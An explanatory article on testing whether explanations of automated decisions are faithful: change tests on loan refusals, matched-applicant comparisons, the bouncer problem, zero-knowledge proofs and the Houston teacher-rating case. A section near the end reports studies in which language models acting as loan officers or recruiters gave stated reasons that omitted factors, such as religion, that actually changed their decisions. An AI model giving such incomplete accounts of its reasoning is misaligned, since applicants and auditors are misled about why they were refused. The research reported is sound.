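| Three years in his job instead of one | 50 | Refused | This counted, but not enough on its own |
| Income of €2,500 instead of €2,400 | 44 | Refused | Income was not decisive |
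| A different postcode | 42 | Refused | A factor that the lender didn't name had no effect |

Choosing the replacement values in advance matters because nearly any factor will change the result if someone moves it far enough. Lind would have got the loan with an income of €3,050, so a lender who picked the value afterwards could use that figure to claim that income was decisive.

The last row tests for omissions. If a different postcode had got Lind the loan, the lender's letter would have been unfaithful even though it was true about missed payments, because it left out another deciding factor. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) covers both mistakes with the rule that an explanation should mention a factor if, and only if, that factor changes the decision. This is slightly too strict for a lender, since time in the job was a real reason even though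 it could not have changed the result alone. The auditor should therefore record the scores as well as the results.

A true reason can also fail the change test. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with less than two years in their job, whatever their score. Removing one missed payment now raises Lind's score to 57, but the software still refuses him. If the auditor changes both facts, to one missed payment and two years in the job, Lind scores 61 and gets the loan. Both obstacles were real and the lender mentioned only one, so the auditor shouldn't conclude that the lender lied. Arunkumar shows that, in general, correcting what an explanation cites can change the outcome only if the explanation cites at least one factor from every separate reason for refusal.

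### Comparing similar people

Changing one entry at a time can produce unrealistic applicants. If the auditor changes an applicant's ethnic group but leaves a postcode where almost nobody from the new group lives, the software may behave oddly, and the auditor will learn little about real applicants.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, avoid this by comparing real people. They match each loan applicant with someone from another group who has similar finances and the same repayment record, then compare how much each factor contributed to the two scores. Two applicants might both get a loan, one because of her income and credit score and the other because of her job history and collateral. A check on approval rates would not detect that the model applied different standards to them. In tests on lending and income data, Popoola and Sheppard found substantial differences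 of this kind in models that passed the usual fairness checks.

The comparison must use the same starting point for both people. Suppose one applicant earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000, and her match earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. They are $10,000 and $7,000 above their own groups' averages, so income seems to have helped the first applicant more, even if the model treats income identically for both. If both incomes are instead measured against $50,000, the figures are $10,000 and $12,000, which differ only by the actual $2,000 gap in income.

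As always with lending data, the repayment records this method needs for refused applicants are missing or estimated, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it gives them a loan. People with similar finances can also differ in other ways, so a difference between their explanations is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination.

### What an outsider can detect

All these tests need access to the system or its records. Lind has one decision and one letter.

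Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, proved that a person can't expose a false explanation by checking it only against their own case. They compare the organisation to a nightclub bouncer who turns a man away because of his skin colour but blames his white shoes. The man is wearing white shoes, so the explanation fits everything he knows. A club that really did ban white shoes would have given him the same decision and the same reason. He can catch the bouncer's lie only by seeing someone else in white shoes be let in.

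Finding such a pair takes many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on a standard dataset of 1,000 German bank customers and swapped sensitive details between customers. Swapping employment, sex and marital status, age and foreign status together changed only 4.25% of decisions. They calculated that a tester would need 160 pairs of applications to be 99% confident of finding a contradiction, or 2,555 if only sex and marital status were swapped. The formula behind the 59-case rule gives lower figures from the same averages, about 107 and 1,700, but no single applicant could submit that many either. The organisation might also block someone who sends hundreds of nearly identical applications.

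A contradiction is strong evidence, but failing to find one proves little. Pooling letters is of limited help when the model is complex and has many inputs. According to *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024), explanations of single decisions by such models often apply to so few similar cases that two people's letters almost never apply to the same ones, so an auditor with only the decisions and letters cannot check one letter against another. With a four-factor formula like the car lender's, a few dozen letters would reveal a lot.

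Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, go further than Huang and Grote's warning about selective counterfactuals. They argue that a complex model rarely has one correct explanation of any kind, so a bank whose interests are opposed to the applicant's can often pick an explanation that suits it without lying. The bank can choose the method, its settings and the comparison group, and each choice may be defensible. On the German bank data, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. In another test, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their explanations for the same prediction could still differ.

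Explanations can also be deliberately made to mislead auditors.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who is allowed to query the system should ignore its explanations and test its decisions directly. This is good advice for a regulator looking for discrimination, who can submit test cases and compare approval rates without relying on what the bank chose to disclose. But these tests wouldn't show Lind whether his own record is correct.

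Even when a decision has many defensible explanations, others can be shown to be wrong. For example, a lender's explanation is wrong if the lender blames income but a change test agreed in advance shows that income made no difference. A regulator could also narrow the choice of explanations by fixing the method and the comparison group before any dispute starts. Bordt and colleagues expect their criticism to apply less to simple models that people can read directly, but they note that nobody has tested such models when the parties have opposing interests.

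### Proofs that keep the model secret

An auditor who replays a decision has to trust that the lender supplied the model it actually used. If the lender treats the model as a trade secret, an applicant can't check this. Cryptography can partly solve this problem.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines two tools. A *commitment* is a short code that the lender calculates from its model and publishes. The code reveals nothing about the model, but it would no longer match if the lender swapped the model for another. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the lender convince someone that a calculation on secret data is correct without showing the data.

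The system explains a decision with a common method called LIME. It creates several hundred slightly altered versions of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the outputs. The factors with the largest weights in that formula become the explanation. The result depends on which altered versions are created, so the applicant and the lender each contribute a random number to prevent the lender from choosing convenient versions. The applicant then receives the decision, the explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model.

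Creating a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The car lender could therefore create proofs for all 900 of its monthly refusals in under 23 hours of computing. A variant that looks for the nearest case with the opposite result took almost five minutes per proof. But the models were tiny, with two layers of 16 units or five to six decision trees, and much larger ones would take more computing.

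| What the proof shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The lender used the model it committed to | Whether it built that model fairly |
| The decision and the explanation came from the same model | Whether an employee changed the decision afterwards |
| The lender followed the agreed explanation method | Whether that method describes the model well |
| The calculation used the data in the application | Whether the data were true |

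If a phone company wrongly reported a missed payment, Lind would get a perfect proof of a decision based on a mistake.

Later work addresses some of the other gaps. *ZKBoost* (2026) lets an organisation prove that it produced a committed model by running a stated training procedure on a committed set of data, without revealing either. *FairZK* (2025) proves a model's score on a fairness measure, but reveals the model's general structure to whoever checks the proof. *ZK-SR117* (2026) proposes a design that would let banks prove to a supervisor that several such measures stay within agreed limits. It would check some of them on only part of the data to reduce computation.

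These proofs would be most useful in disputes over secrecy. A credit agency that refuses to show its model could at least prove that it hasn't changed the model for a particular customer. But someone still has to decide which model, method and limits are acceptable. A regulator that can inspect the system in confidence may learn more from a replay and a few change tests than from a proof.

### When a language model gives the reasons

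Some organisations use a language model to make or recommend decisions, and the model can produce fluent reasons for them on request. Those reasons are newly generated text rather than a record of how the model reached its answer, so they need the same tests as any other explanation.

The 2025 Anthropic study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39%. Both models are now well behind the best ones.

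Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran change tests on seven models that acted as loan officers, recruiters and admissions staff. Software listed factors that might affect the decisions. For each factor, it wrote two versions of each application that differed only in that factor and checked whether the model's decision changed. A factor counted as hidden if it had a statistically significant effect and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

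In the loan test, adding one sentence about religion made Claude Sonnet 4 approve applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical figures, it treated the applicant's debt as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. Several models also favoured female job candidates by about three to five points without citing gender.

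These effects are small, and for about a third of the hidden factors the 95% range includes zero. An auditor checking 59 cases would almost certainly miss effects this small. But a gap of 3.7 percentage points would affect 37 of every 1,000 applicants, and nobody reading the letters would suspect it.

Larger models describe their own behaviour better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked each of ten models to make a small edit to a text that would change its own answer, then gave it the edited text to see whether its answer changed. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Telling the models to start by identifying their key reasons made the edits look more like human reasoning but tended to make them less faithful. An organisation that adjusts its instructions until the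 explanations sound right could therefore make them less accurate. The tasks were judging film reviews and comparing sentences, so the exact figures may not carry over to loan decisions.

Other organisations decide by fixed rules and use a language model only to word the explanation. Arunkumar tested 20 models in this role. When several separate reasons applied, explanations from the best commercial models gave the person a way to succeed in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 23% for the weakest model. Even models that reasoned at length often left something out when there were four or more reasons. Asking for every rule behind the refusal helped every freely available model that had room to improve.

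A high score on that test shows that the advice could work, but a model that makes decisions itself may still not report its real reasons. Where fixed rules make the decision, Arunkumar's approach is the safest. Ordinary software lists every rule that led to the refusal, and the language model at most puts the list into plain words. Where the language model makes the decision, the organisation should run change tests on a large sample before relying on the model's stated reasons.

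### Houston's teachers and the 2027 investigation

In a case that reached court, the Houston school district had rated its teachers by how much they improved pupils' test results, as estimated by software from the company SAS. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, the district didn't verify the scores, and an expert working for the teachers could not reproduce them.

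The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, a federal judge rejected most of its claims but let the claim about fair procedure go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. The district had also told teachers that it would not correct a score promptly, since changing one teacher's data meant rerunning the whole analysis and might change everyone else's score. A teacher can't check her score by replaying the calculation from her own file, however complete, because the score depends on thousands of colleagues' records.

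The judge did not order SAS to publish its software. He reasoned that the company could keep it secret, but that the district might then be unable to use it to dismiss people. The district settled before trial, in October 2017, agreeing not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as teachers could not verify them, and paying $237,000 in legal fees. The ruling therefore isn't a final judgment that such scores are unlawful, and it rests on constitutional duties that bind public employers but not a private warehouse.

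The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) announced on 11 November 2026 that its joint action for 2027 will cover automated decisions in hiring, including software that screens candidates. National authorities will examine how employers respect the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access, which includes the right to an explanation. Each authority can choose whether to take part, so scrutiny of employers may vary by country.

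Regulators can demand the records and system access that applicants lack, so they could run all three kinds of test. For each employer, a regulator could sample 59 rejected candidates, check what they asked for and received, and then replay the rejections and change the factor the employer named. The sample should come from all rejections, not just those the employer classes as automated, because the ICO's recruitment study suggests employers often misclassify them.
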